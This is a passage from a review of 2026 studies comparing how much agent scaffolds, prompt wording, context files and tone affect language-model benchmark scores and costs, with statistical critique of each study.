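The choice of models also explains much of the apparent conflict between Zhang and colleagues and *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks. Pass rates for different models on the same scaffold ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%, a spread of 16.8 points. The spread was smaller when only the scaffold changed, at 4.9 points across five scaffolds for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points across three for Claude Opus 4.7. *Agents' Last Exam* concludes that the model matters about three times as much as the scaffold.

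They count 12 models in that comparison, although their results list 14. Many of the models are much weaker than the leaders. The top five models' scores spanned only 7.0 points, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7's scores across different scaffolds. These results therefore don't contradict the thesis for models of similar strength.

The 4.9-point spread between the five scaffolds could be entirely noise, though the 16.8-point spread between models could not. Most of the scaffold comparisons rest on single runs of about 150 tasks. If 13% of outcomes flipped between runs, as they did at the median in Liu and Han's hard set, the best and worst of five runs of one unchanged agent would differ by 4.8 points on average.

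*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers a wider range of benchmarks, also reports a larger range between models than between scaffolds, by a factor of 5.2 after adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. That ratio, too, applies only to the models and scaffolds in the study.

Some researchers attribute a much smaller share of the variance to scaffolds because they analyse individual attempts instead of average scores. Liu and Han cite a 2026 decomposition by Srinivasan in which differences between agents explained under 3% of the variance in outcomes, and how well particular agents suited particular tasks explained 7% to 23%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

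These percentages look tiny because a single attempt can only pass or fail, and most of the variation comes from the task and from luck. Suppose two scaffolds solve 45% and 55% of tasks. A 10-point gain would matter a great deal to a buyer, yet the scaffold explains only 1% of the variance in outcomes:

0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01

By the same arithmetic, a share of 3% could correspond to a gap of 17 points between two scaffolds. If roughly half of all attempts succeed, the shares in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* correspond to standard deviations of about 3 points between scaffolds and 8 points between models. The model still matters more there, but the scaffold's contribution is easier to judge as "about 3 points" than as "0.3%".

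Researchers must also decide how to attribute the interaction between model and scaffold. Zhang and colleagues count it as part of the scaffold's effect when they state their thesis, and Wang and colleagues include it in what they call the harness share. But if Claude does better in one scaffold and GPT in another, the difference depends as much on the models as on the scaffolds. Reporting the interaction separately avoids having to assign it to either.

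The thesis is hardest to test where it relies on models being of "similar strength". If models count as similar only when their scores are close, their scores vary little by definition, and almost any difference between scaffolds will be larger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent test of similarity, and that scaffolds affected the leaderboard they used to choose their models.

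### What disclosure would repair

Zhang and colleagues propose that every leaderboard entry include a Harness Card, a list of the scaffold's settings under seven headings, such as tools, context, and checking. The card for their full scaffold lists a limit of 50 steps, a context of 32,000 tokens, and up to three attempts at a failed tool call. If a rival entry's card listed a limit of 200 steps, a reader could see that the comparison was unequal. The cards would also give other researchers a better chance of repeating the runs.

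A card doesn't show how many points the extra steps added. Measuring that requires a comparison, and Zhang and colleagues set the minimum at two models in each of two scaffolds. A leaderboard can instead require the same scaffold for every model, which gives a clean ranking of models in that scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, though, choosing either Browser-Use or SeeAct would have helped one company's models.

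Disclosing settings also doesn't address unequal tuning or lucky runs. A card would need to cover discarded versions and runs too, as Vaccaro's preregistration template does for pilot work.

Serious faults can go unnoticed even in open code. Kapoor and colleagues tested a customer-service scaffold from the official repository of the benchmark TAU-bench. The scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark itself, but the team discovered this leak only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search the agents' logs. They dropped the scaffold from their analysis and published the logs so that others could look for faults they had missed.

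Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name or telling customers. Submitters can't disclose a change they don't know about, so two entries with identical cards may have used different models.

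## Experiments that swap the whole scaffold and keep the model

Researchers can measure a scaffold's effect directly by running one model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds. Several teams did this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Liu and Han compared three coding products and found mostly small differences in pass rate, while Jason Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports gaps of up to 28 points. Much of the conflict comes from other things that changed along with the scaffold.

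### Three coding products and their reruns

Liu and Han chose products with very different designs. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens the conversation. Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode have long system prompts and separate tools for reading and editing files, and they use compaction to shorten the conversation. Liu and Han ran the products much as their developers ship them, apart from a few settings such as a shared limit of 300 steps. During a task, the agent could reach the model but not the open internet.

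Seven models attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators expected to take a person at least an hour. The models ranged from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which ran on local servers, to Claude Opus 5.5. Four of them also attempted 447 easier tasks. Every model repeated at least one set-up unchanged, a control that earlier comparisons lacked.

No scaffold came out ahead overall. On the hard tasks, each had the best score with two of the models, and two scaffolds tied for best with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds' scores differed by at most 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code, which comes from the same company, than in the other two scaffolds. It passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

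At the median, swapping the scaffold flipped 13% of outcomes on the hard tasks, the same as a rerun, while swapping the model flipped 26%. The match between swaps and reruns is weaker evidence than it looks. If a task passes with probability p in one scaffold and q in the other, then

flip rate after a swap − average flip rate of reruns = average of (p − q)² over the tasks

A scaffold that raised the chance of success by 10 points on every task would add only 1 point to the flip rate, so equal flip rates don't rule out a substantial gain.

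Equal flip rates make it unlikely that each scaffold has many tasks only it can solve. If one scaffold always solved a tenth of the tasks and the other always failed them, the flip rate would be 10 points higher for a swap than for a rerun. Liu and Han also looked for such tasks directly, using the two Qwen models. They found 12 cases in which a pair of scaffolds disagreed on a task in both runs, and the same scaffold solved the task both times in only 5 of them.

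### Why "no significant difference" is not "equivalent"

Liu and Han calculated that a comparison on the 45 hard tasks would miss a true 13-point difference about half the time. They therefore tested for equivalence on the 447 easier tasks.

For each pair of scaffolds, they checked whether the 90% interval for the difference fell entirely within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero. An interval inside the margin is equivalent to passing two tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a lead as large as the margin and the other ruling out a deficit that large. The table gives each difference in points, with its interval in brackets.

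| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

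Eight of the 12 intervals lie within 5 points of zero. The comparison of Claude Code with OpenCode on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B shows why the distinction matters. Its interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes a 6-point lead for Claude Code, so the two aren't equivalent either. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent has an interval from 0.4 to 3.9. Claude Code is probably a little better there, but by less than 5 points. (The lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.)

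Five points is a loose standard. Liu and Han mention a vendor that advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code, and several of the intervals that passed include a gain of that size. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the data rule out an average difference of more than 2 points. But Claude Code was ahead on two of the models and behind on the other two, so the average is little help to someone who uses just one of them.

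Liu and Han tightened the equivalence margin from 10 points to 5 after the larger set had run. Choosing a margin after the data are in is normally suspect, but this change made equivalence harder to claim, and readers can apply their own margin to the published intervals.

Whether a small difference matters depends on the work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code the agent had already written. All ten models ran in mini-SWE-agent, and on average they completed 51% of the chains. An agent with an independent 97% chance of getting each request right will get through all 20 without a mistake 54% of the time, and one with a 98% chance will do so 67% of the time. A 1-point difference on single tasks, which almost no scaffold comparison could detect, would then become a difference of about 12 points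 on a long project.

A single run can give a misleading result, even on 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the scores of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode differed by 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 points in the second. The second difference was statistically significant after correction, so anyone who had seen only that run would have reported a scaffold effect. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

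### The exceptions

The four differences that could exceed 5 points all involve OpenCode and the Qwen models. The largest were with Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds.

The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. OpenCode capped each response at about 32,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. When Qwen's reasoning ran past the cap, the response broke off and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed, and in 32 the agent had not changed any code. Responses also broke off in 52 attempts with Claude Code, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one attempt to the cap.

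If OpenCode's 34 attempts had passed as often as its others, its score would have risen by about 5.5 points, more than half the deficit. That estimate is probably too high, because models tend to reason longest about the hardest tasks.

To test this explanation, Liu and Han raised OpenCode's cap fourfold on 73 affected tasks, and the number of successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). They also reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed in this way, with and without Claude Code's prompt to continue. The pass rate was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

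OpenCode had failed all 41 tasks the first time, but when rerun unchanged it passed 58.5% of its attempts. Tasks chosen because an agent failed them tend to go better on a second try, a pattern called regression to the mean. Without the unchanged rerun, the prompt would have appeared to raise the pass rate from zero to 63.4%.

OpenCode also had the largest lead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it passed 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 percentage points (90% interval: 7 to 23). This is the largest of 21 differences on those tasks, so it probably overstates the true effect. On the easier tasks OpenCode led by only 1.8 points, so its lead on the two sets combined was about 3 points.

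On both sets of tasks, OpenCode's performance relative to other scaffolds varied between models by more than chance would explain. The leaderboard data also showed this interaction between scaffold and model. A developer would avoid OpenCode after testing it only with Qwen3.8-27B, but recommend it after testing it only with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on hard tasks.

### Parts and releases of one scaffold

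Liu and Han also altered Claude Code while keeping Claude Opus 5 as the model. In separate tests, they removed the file-editing tools, removed the command line, and used a release from a year earlier. The model passed between 34 and 37 of the 45 hard tasks each time, compared with 35 or 36 in the unmodified product. It seems to have worked around the missing tools. With so few tasks, though, the tests could have missed a real loss of several points.

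The old release cost less than half as much per task, mainly because it did not turn on extended reasoning by default. Similarly, when Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in tasks solved. One objection to their test is that developers may adapt new releases to new models, so a fixed older model would not benefit. The result with Claude Opus 5 partly answers this objection, because the model was newer than the old release and still did about as well in it.

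### A 28-point gap on research questions

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 139 of them, 53 at the easiest level and 86 at the next, and planned three attempts at each with five models in three scaffolds. The baseline was ReAct, a loop that alternates reasoning with tool use. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one role plans, another acts and a third judges the answer. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

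Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold because they would need less help. Starace rejected the prediction because the largest gap came from Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study. On the harder questions, it scored 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% in ReAct.

The size of that gap is uncertain because 348 of the 6,255 planned attempts, all with Claude models, never finished. Most of these failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code for web pages that the software couldn't handle. This error affected only the two planning scaffolds, and the 28-point figure leaves those attempts out. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. If all 43 attempts lost to the error in Planner-Actor-Rater had succeeded, the gap would have been 31 points, so 28 is close to the maximum possible. The true figure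 is probably lower, because the error tended to occur in conversations so long that the software had trimmed earlier web results, and long conversations often involve hard questions.

The difference in tools is a bigger problem. The registered plan gave all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct ran with the tools from its standard implementation. It had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of planning and of different tools. Starace discloses this and calls the comparison between the two planning scaffolds the clean one.

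The table gives both kinds of gap, in points, on the harder questions. Where there are two figures, the first counts attempts lost to the web-page error as failures and the second excludes them.

| Model | Largest gap among all three scaffolds | Gap between the two with the same tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 / 26.2 | 20.2 / 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 / 22.1 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 / 27.9 | 4.3 / 1.3 |
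| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

When the scaffolds have the same tools, the Opus gap nearly disappears, and Haiku, the weakest model, has by far the largest gap. This roughly matches Starace's prediction, although Gemini is a partial exception. The pattern is similar on the easier questions, where Haiku's gap is at least 23 points and no other model's exceeds 6. A single pair of scaffolds can't establish a general rule about strong and weak models, but the case against the prediction relies largely on a baseline with different tools.

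Starace also departed from the plan by turning off the models' reasoning modes, because their cost was unpredictable. A model that can't reason privately before it acts may benefit more from a separate planning step, so the gaps might be smaller in normal use. Starace never ran the planned check on GAIA's held-out questions either. The original plan is public, so readers can weigh all of these changes.

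### A vendor's scaffold against a neutral one

In *Harness or Model?*, Mohsen Arjmandi found that two models solved about as many tasks in an open-source scaffold as in their own companies' scaffolds. The 80 tasks came from private company code and from programming contests held after the models' training, and each set-up attempted every task twice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with any provider. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's Codex and 54.4% in deepagents.

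Neither result establishes that the scaffolds are equivalent. The 95% interval for Anthropic's scaffold runs from a 10-point disadvantage to a 7.5-point advantage with Opus, and from a 4.4-point disadvantage to a 6.9-point advantage with GPT-5.5. The task pool was also unusual. In an earlier screening run, the two vendors' set-ups had disagreed on 30% of the tasks in the pool, compared with 9% of all the tasks screened.

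Arjmandi then noticed that the near-zero average for Opus combined two opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from company code and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest tasks. If the type of task made no difference, a contrast this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time.

That figure overstates the evidence, because Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results and can't say how many other splits were considered. The original plan predicted that any advantage might be concentrated in certain kinds of task, but it did not specify which. The adjusted figure also depends on how many tests the correction for multiple tests covers. It was 10% with seven tests and 1.3% with four. The contest result amounts to the equivalent of four or five tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved every contest task in both scaffolds. It would be reasonable to test the split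 in a new study, but not to choose a scaffold based on it.

The first version of the paper, in August 2026, described the study as preregistered. The September revision withdrew that description. Arjmandi had saved the plan in the project's own files before the scored runs began, but had not registered it publicly.

### Why the results differ

Some of the largest gaps arise because a scaffold is badly connected to the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran seven scaffolds with each of three models on 350 tasks, three times each. On this benchmark, connecting one scaffold fully raised its score from 19.1% to 73.4%, as mentioned earlier. That 54.3-point gain is about twice the 27.4-point spread that Liu and Han cite from the same work for five scaffolds on one model.

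Such faults can be easy to miss. OpenCode downloads its file-search program the first time it needs it, which is impossible without internet access. Liu and Han noticed this and installed the program in advance. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hard tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a less careful team would have blamed OpenCode for this fault in the test.

Context limits can also create a large effect. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Lewis (2026) that shortened old tool results as the conversation grew. Shortening them nearly doubled a small model's score when the context window held only about 20,000 tokens, but *Harness or Model?* notes that it had almost no effect in a wide window. mini-SWE-agent, which can't shorten a conversation, ran out of room on 11 of the 45 hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. The other two scaffolds both failed 8 of those 11 tasks, so running out of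 room hurt mini-SWE-agent's score less than the 11 cases suggest.

Model strength matters too, partly because a scaffold can only change the result on tasks that the model might either pass or fail. On 391 of the easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 358 in all three scaffolds and failed 15 in all three, so the result differed between scaffolds on only 18.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* has a similar ceiling. It ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, PI and OpenCode. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95% and 98% in every scaffold, with gaps between best and worst of 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively. Inkling, a weaker model, scored 84.1% in PI and 91.6% in OpenCode. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in PI and 32 in OpenCode, while neither stronger model's total varied by more than four tasks. A small gap on a benchmark that a model has nearly mastered is therefore poor evidence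 of how much the scaffold matters on harder work, where the model is less certain to succeed.

The type of task seems to explain less. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each scaffold on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, compared OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands using two models. The scaffold had a modest effect on quality, and none of the three was consistently best.

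The GAIA study probably stands apart more because of its scaffolds than its questions. Liu and Han compared finished products whose developers have had time to fix the obvious weaknesses. Starace compared a standard loop with two experimental designs, one of which did not suit Haiku at all. Both sets of results can be right, because replacing one mature coding product with another usually changes the score by a few points, while a loop that suits the model badly or lacks a useful tool can lower it by 20 or more.

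### Differences in cost

Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in pass rate. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

Most of the cost comes from sending the conversation back to the model at every step. Let P be the fixed text in each call, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the task. Let g be the number of tokens that each step adds to the conversation, and n the number of steps. If the scaffold never shortens the conversation,

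total input = n × P + g × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a scaffold with a short prompt can still use more input tokens if the model takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code sent about 17,000 tokens of fixed text, added about 1,300 tokens per step and took 104 steps on average. With the same model, mini-SWE-agent sent about 1,400 tokens of fixed text, added about 1,040 per step and took 141 steps on average. The formula gives roughly 8.7 million input tokens per task for Claude Code and 10.5 million for mini-SWE-agent.

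Other studies also found that token use and cost depend on the pairing of model and scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same amount in every scaffold. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a test by the Belgian research institute imec, the cost of a solved task ranged from $0.35 to $0.70 depending on the combination.

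Vats and Golev ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, once each on 50 command-line tasks. The pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but OpenCode's reported token use per solved task was about 40 times that of Goose. This is the most dramatic figure in this section and also the least reliable, because Goose's counter probably missed most of the input. For Goose with Qwen 3.6 Plus, the reported total works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is hardly enough for a system prompt, let alone a growing conversation. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds report tokens differently. OpenCode and OpenHands used the same counting method, and their token use per solved task differed less than twofold.

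Arjmandi overcounted the input tokens used by deepagents and later corrected the error. Some scaffolds include cached text, which the provider has recently processed and bills at a discount, in their input count, while others list it separately. The deepagents count already included it, but Arjmandi's software added it again, so a call with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, was recorded as 1,950. The August version reported that a solved task cost 2.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's scaffold and 1.8 times as much as in Codex. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Anthropic's scaffold and about 1.2 for Codex.

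Even the corrected ratio for Anthropic is uncertain. Arjmandi compared the estimates with what the accounts were actually charged. The OpenAI figures agreed to within 4%, but the Anthropic account was charged $288 more than the records accounted for, probably because 58 runs ended without reporting their usage. Deepagents cost 2.3 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold if all of that money went on deepagents, but about a third less if it all went on Anthropic's scaffold.

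## Experiments on single add-ons: prompts, context files, skills and tools

Most developers keep their existing scaffold and add something to it, such as a line in the prompt, a context file or a skill. An add-on is easier to test than a whole scaffold because the tester can run the same software with and without it. The measured effects range from zero to more than 20 points. The add-ons that improve results usually give the model specific information about its task.

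### Rudeness, threats and tips

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that ChatGPT-4o did better when the user was rude. They wrote 50 questions, each in five tones, and the model answered 80.8% correctly in the very polite version and 84.8% in the very rude one, a gap equivalent to two questions.

The same researchers later ran a larger test in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026). They put seven different openings in front of 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Four models answered every version ten times. The table gives the average accuracy for four of the openings.

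| Opening | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 88.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 87.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Very rude | 88.2% | 87.0% | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Threatening | 88.7% | 86.9% | 88.6% | 87.0% |

With ChatGPT-4o, the very rude opening now scored slightly below the very polite one. The threat, which warned of permanent termination after a wrong answer, did a little better than the neutral opening on the two OpenAI models and a little worse on the two Gemini models. The widest gap between the best and worst of the seven openings was 3.0 points, with Flash Lite. If any two openings led to different results on 8% of the questions, the gap between the best and worst of seven equally good openings would average about 2.3 points by chance. Flash Lite also gave identical results in all ten runs, so repeating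 the test added no information.

The length of the answers changed much more. Flash Lite wrote 80% more after the polite opening than after the neutral one. But the neutral opening asked for "the single letter" of the answer, the rude one forbade extra text, and the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. The difference in length could therefore come from the tone or from the request for a short answer. A better control would have made the same request in each tone.

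*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found a weak effect in the opposite direction. It tested three models on 1,446 questions from six subjects, asking each one ten times in each of three tones. Rudeness lowered the scores of the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects, but most differences were no longer significant when the subjects were combined. Three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones make 54 comparisons, and two or three of those would look significant by chance.

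Some users promise the model money. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 models with eight puzzles that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each puzzle 20 times under each of five prompts. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt offered 50 cents per correct answer and 68.1% when it said there would be no payment. When the prompt also told the model it was a human participant, both figures were 68.6%. Some of the published p-values exceed 1, which is impossible, but the estimates and their standard errors make an average gain of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely.

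A prompt can make a model write more before it answers, and more writing means more computation. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain the result by arguing that a model has no effort to hold back because the prompt doesn't change how it computes. The experiment also capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, including private reasoning, which left little room for extra work. A tip might conceivably do more for an agent with a large token budget, but this experiment provides no evidence that it would.

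### Large swings that cancel in the average

A prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's performance on a single question. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton School, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The team asked every question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

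On one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two wordings. On another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. If d_i is the difference on question i, the effect on the score is

average effect = (1/n) × Σ d_i

The ten largest per-question differences in one direction add up to 3.15 correct answers per pass through the test, and the ten largest in the other direction add up to 3.99. The net effect of these 20 questions on the score is 0.84 answers out of 198, or 0.4 points.

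Differences of 60 points in 100 attempts are far too large to be ordinary sampling noise. But nobody has found a way to predict which questions will benefit from "please", so users can't take advantage of these differences. A developer who demonstrated the polite prompt on the first question would mislead people about whether politeness helps in general, even though the result for that question was true.

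Results in the report also depend heavily on how success is defined. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 attempts, and about 47% correctly in more than half of the attempts. By the second measure, GPT-4o did 4.0 points better when ordered than when asked politely (p = 0.065), while GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better when asked politely (p = 0.006). The GPT-4o mini result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons between these two wordings, but not after one for all 36 comparisons between prompts in the report.

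An instruction about how to format the answer had a clearer effect. Removing it lowered the share of questions that the models got right every time by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini, but the share they got right more than half the time changed by only 1.5 points. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without helping them solve more problems. Consistency can be useful in an agent because the software around the model often has to read its answers automatically.

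### Step-by-step prompts and expert roles

Some prompting tricks were introduced with much larger claims. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff retested several of them on six models in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). They picked 150 questions from each of five reasoning benchmarks and checked all 750 by hand, because many benchmark questions contain errors.

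- Adding "Let's think step by step" made no difference on average. An earlier study had reported an average improvement of 36%.
- Telling the model that it was an expert raised accuracy by about 1 point, which was not significant.
- Emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career" also added about 1 point, again not significant.
- Repeating the question helped the two Llama 3 models significantly but none of the others.

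The claimed relative improvement from the emotional appeals was 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues checked the original figures and found that this came from the best-performing of 11 phrases. The average relative improvement across all 11 was 2.58%.

The retest was less sensitive to changes in individual models' scores, because with 150 questions per benchmark, a score had to change by roughly 11 points to be statistically significant. With the step-by-step prompt, Llama 3-70B gained 8.7 points on one benchmark and lost 11.3 on another. Only the loss was significant, and across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, one or two such results would arise by chance.

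The failed replication also doesn't show that reasoning in steps is useless. GPT-4o's answers averaged 931 characters with the prompt and 531 without it, which is long enough to include some reasoning. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning adds little if the model already does so. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Vaugrante and colleagues also found no gain with the older GPT-3.5, which often answered without showing its reasoning.

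Newer studies also find that such additions rarely raise accuracy. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models recognise psychological themes, such as gratitude, in text. Adding a persona, step-by-step reasoning or explanations never significantly improved on the basic prompt. The biggest gain was for Llama 3.3 on one theme, from 0.51 to 0.60 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms.

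*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) covered 1,140 open-ended questions and 38 expert roles. Personas made little difference overall. They did best on requests for advice in medicine and psychology, while the plain prompt was often better when the user wanted a short explanation of a concept. Personas mainly changed the style of the answers, so a judge may give a higher grade to an answer that sounds like a doctor's even if it is no more correct.

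### Context files: more obedience, no clear gain

A context file could more plausibly help an agent than a threat could, because it gives the agent information about a project. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the companies that make coding agents recommend using one.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each in its own company's scaffold: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder. SWE-bench's projects have no context files, so the researchers built a second benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. They compared three conditions: no context file, a file generated by the agent, and the developers' file.

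In the paper's first version, from February 2026, the developers' files raised the success rate by about 4 points on average. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench tasks and 2 points on the new benchmark. They reduced success in five of the eight combinations of agent and benchmark. If they made no difference, there would still be a 36% chance of a reduction in five or more. Each agent attempted each task only once. Even so, the abstract stated that context files "tend to *reduce* task success rates", which didn't fit the result for the developers' files. A later version concludes that neither effect is statistically significant and that context files don't improve performance.

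The effect on cost is better established. Generated files raised cost by 20% on one benchmark and 23% on the other, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. The increase came from agents following the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Agents given context files also ran more tests and read more files. But a description of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

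Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, seemed to find the opposite. They ran Codex on 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without each repository's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time per task fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 17%. A faster server could explain the shorter time but not the drop in tokens.

Lulla and colleagues did not measure whether the code worked. They confirmed that the output of 50 tasks contained real attempts, which rules out empty answers but not wrong ones. An agent that stops sooner might be more efficient or just less careful. Their tasks were also small, with no more than 100 changed lines in up to five files, which could be why their cost result differs from Gloaguen and colleagues' result on larger jobs. The median total of input and output tokens barely changed, so the saving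 in money was probably smaller than the saving in time.

In both studies, a language model wrote the task descriptions after seeing the human solution. Gloaguen and colleagues told it not to reveal the answer and found no leaks in a 10% sample. But a detailed description might still include some of the information the agent would otherwise get from a context file. The files would then look less useful than they are with the short bug reports people usually write.

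### An ablation with 288 runs

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) measured both correctness and speed. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times each in three conditions: with no context file, with the whole file in every prompt, and with a set of reference pages the agent could consult on demand.

Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts without a file, 55.6% with the full file and 55.6% with the reference pages. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% under the same three conditions. Khatri states that any effect is below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but also calculates that the study had only a 57% chance of detecting a true 30-point effect.

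The tasks explain the apparent conflict between these statements. Most were so easy or so hard that the agent always passed or always failed, whatever it had read. The observed differences were therefore close to zero, as were those in the resampled data from which Khatri derived the limits. The limits apply to tasks like these. A set with more borderline tasks might show a larger effect, and Khatri accepts that the study does not establish equivalence.

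Which tasks are borderline depends on the agent. Six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for only one of the two agents. Khatri suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed partly because tasks that are informative for one agent are useless for another. A tester who screens tasks with Codex and then uses them to test Claude Code may end up with few informative tasks.

According to Khatri's simulation, detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri adds that extra repeats barely help, but in the same simulation, going from three repeats to ten raises the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Adding tasks is better, but a researcher who can't find more would still gain a lot from extra repeats.

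Khatri's explanation of why the context files didn't help is more informative than the averages. In several near-misses, the agent understood the project but built the wrong thing. For example, one task required code that renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. No ordinary context file would contain that design decision. Khatri made 36 further attempts at two such tasks, and the file never turned a failure into a pass.

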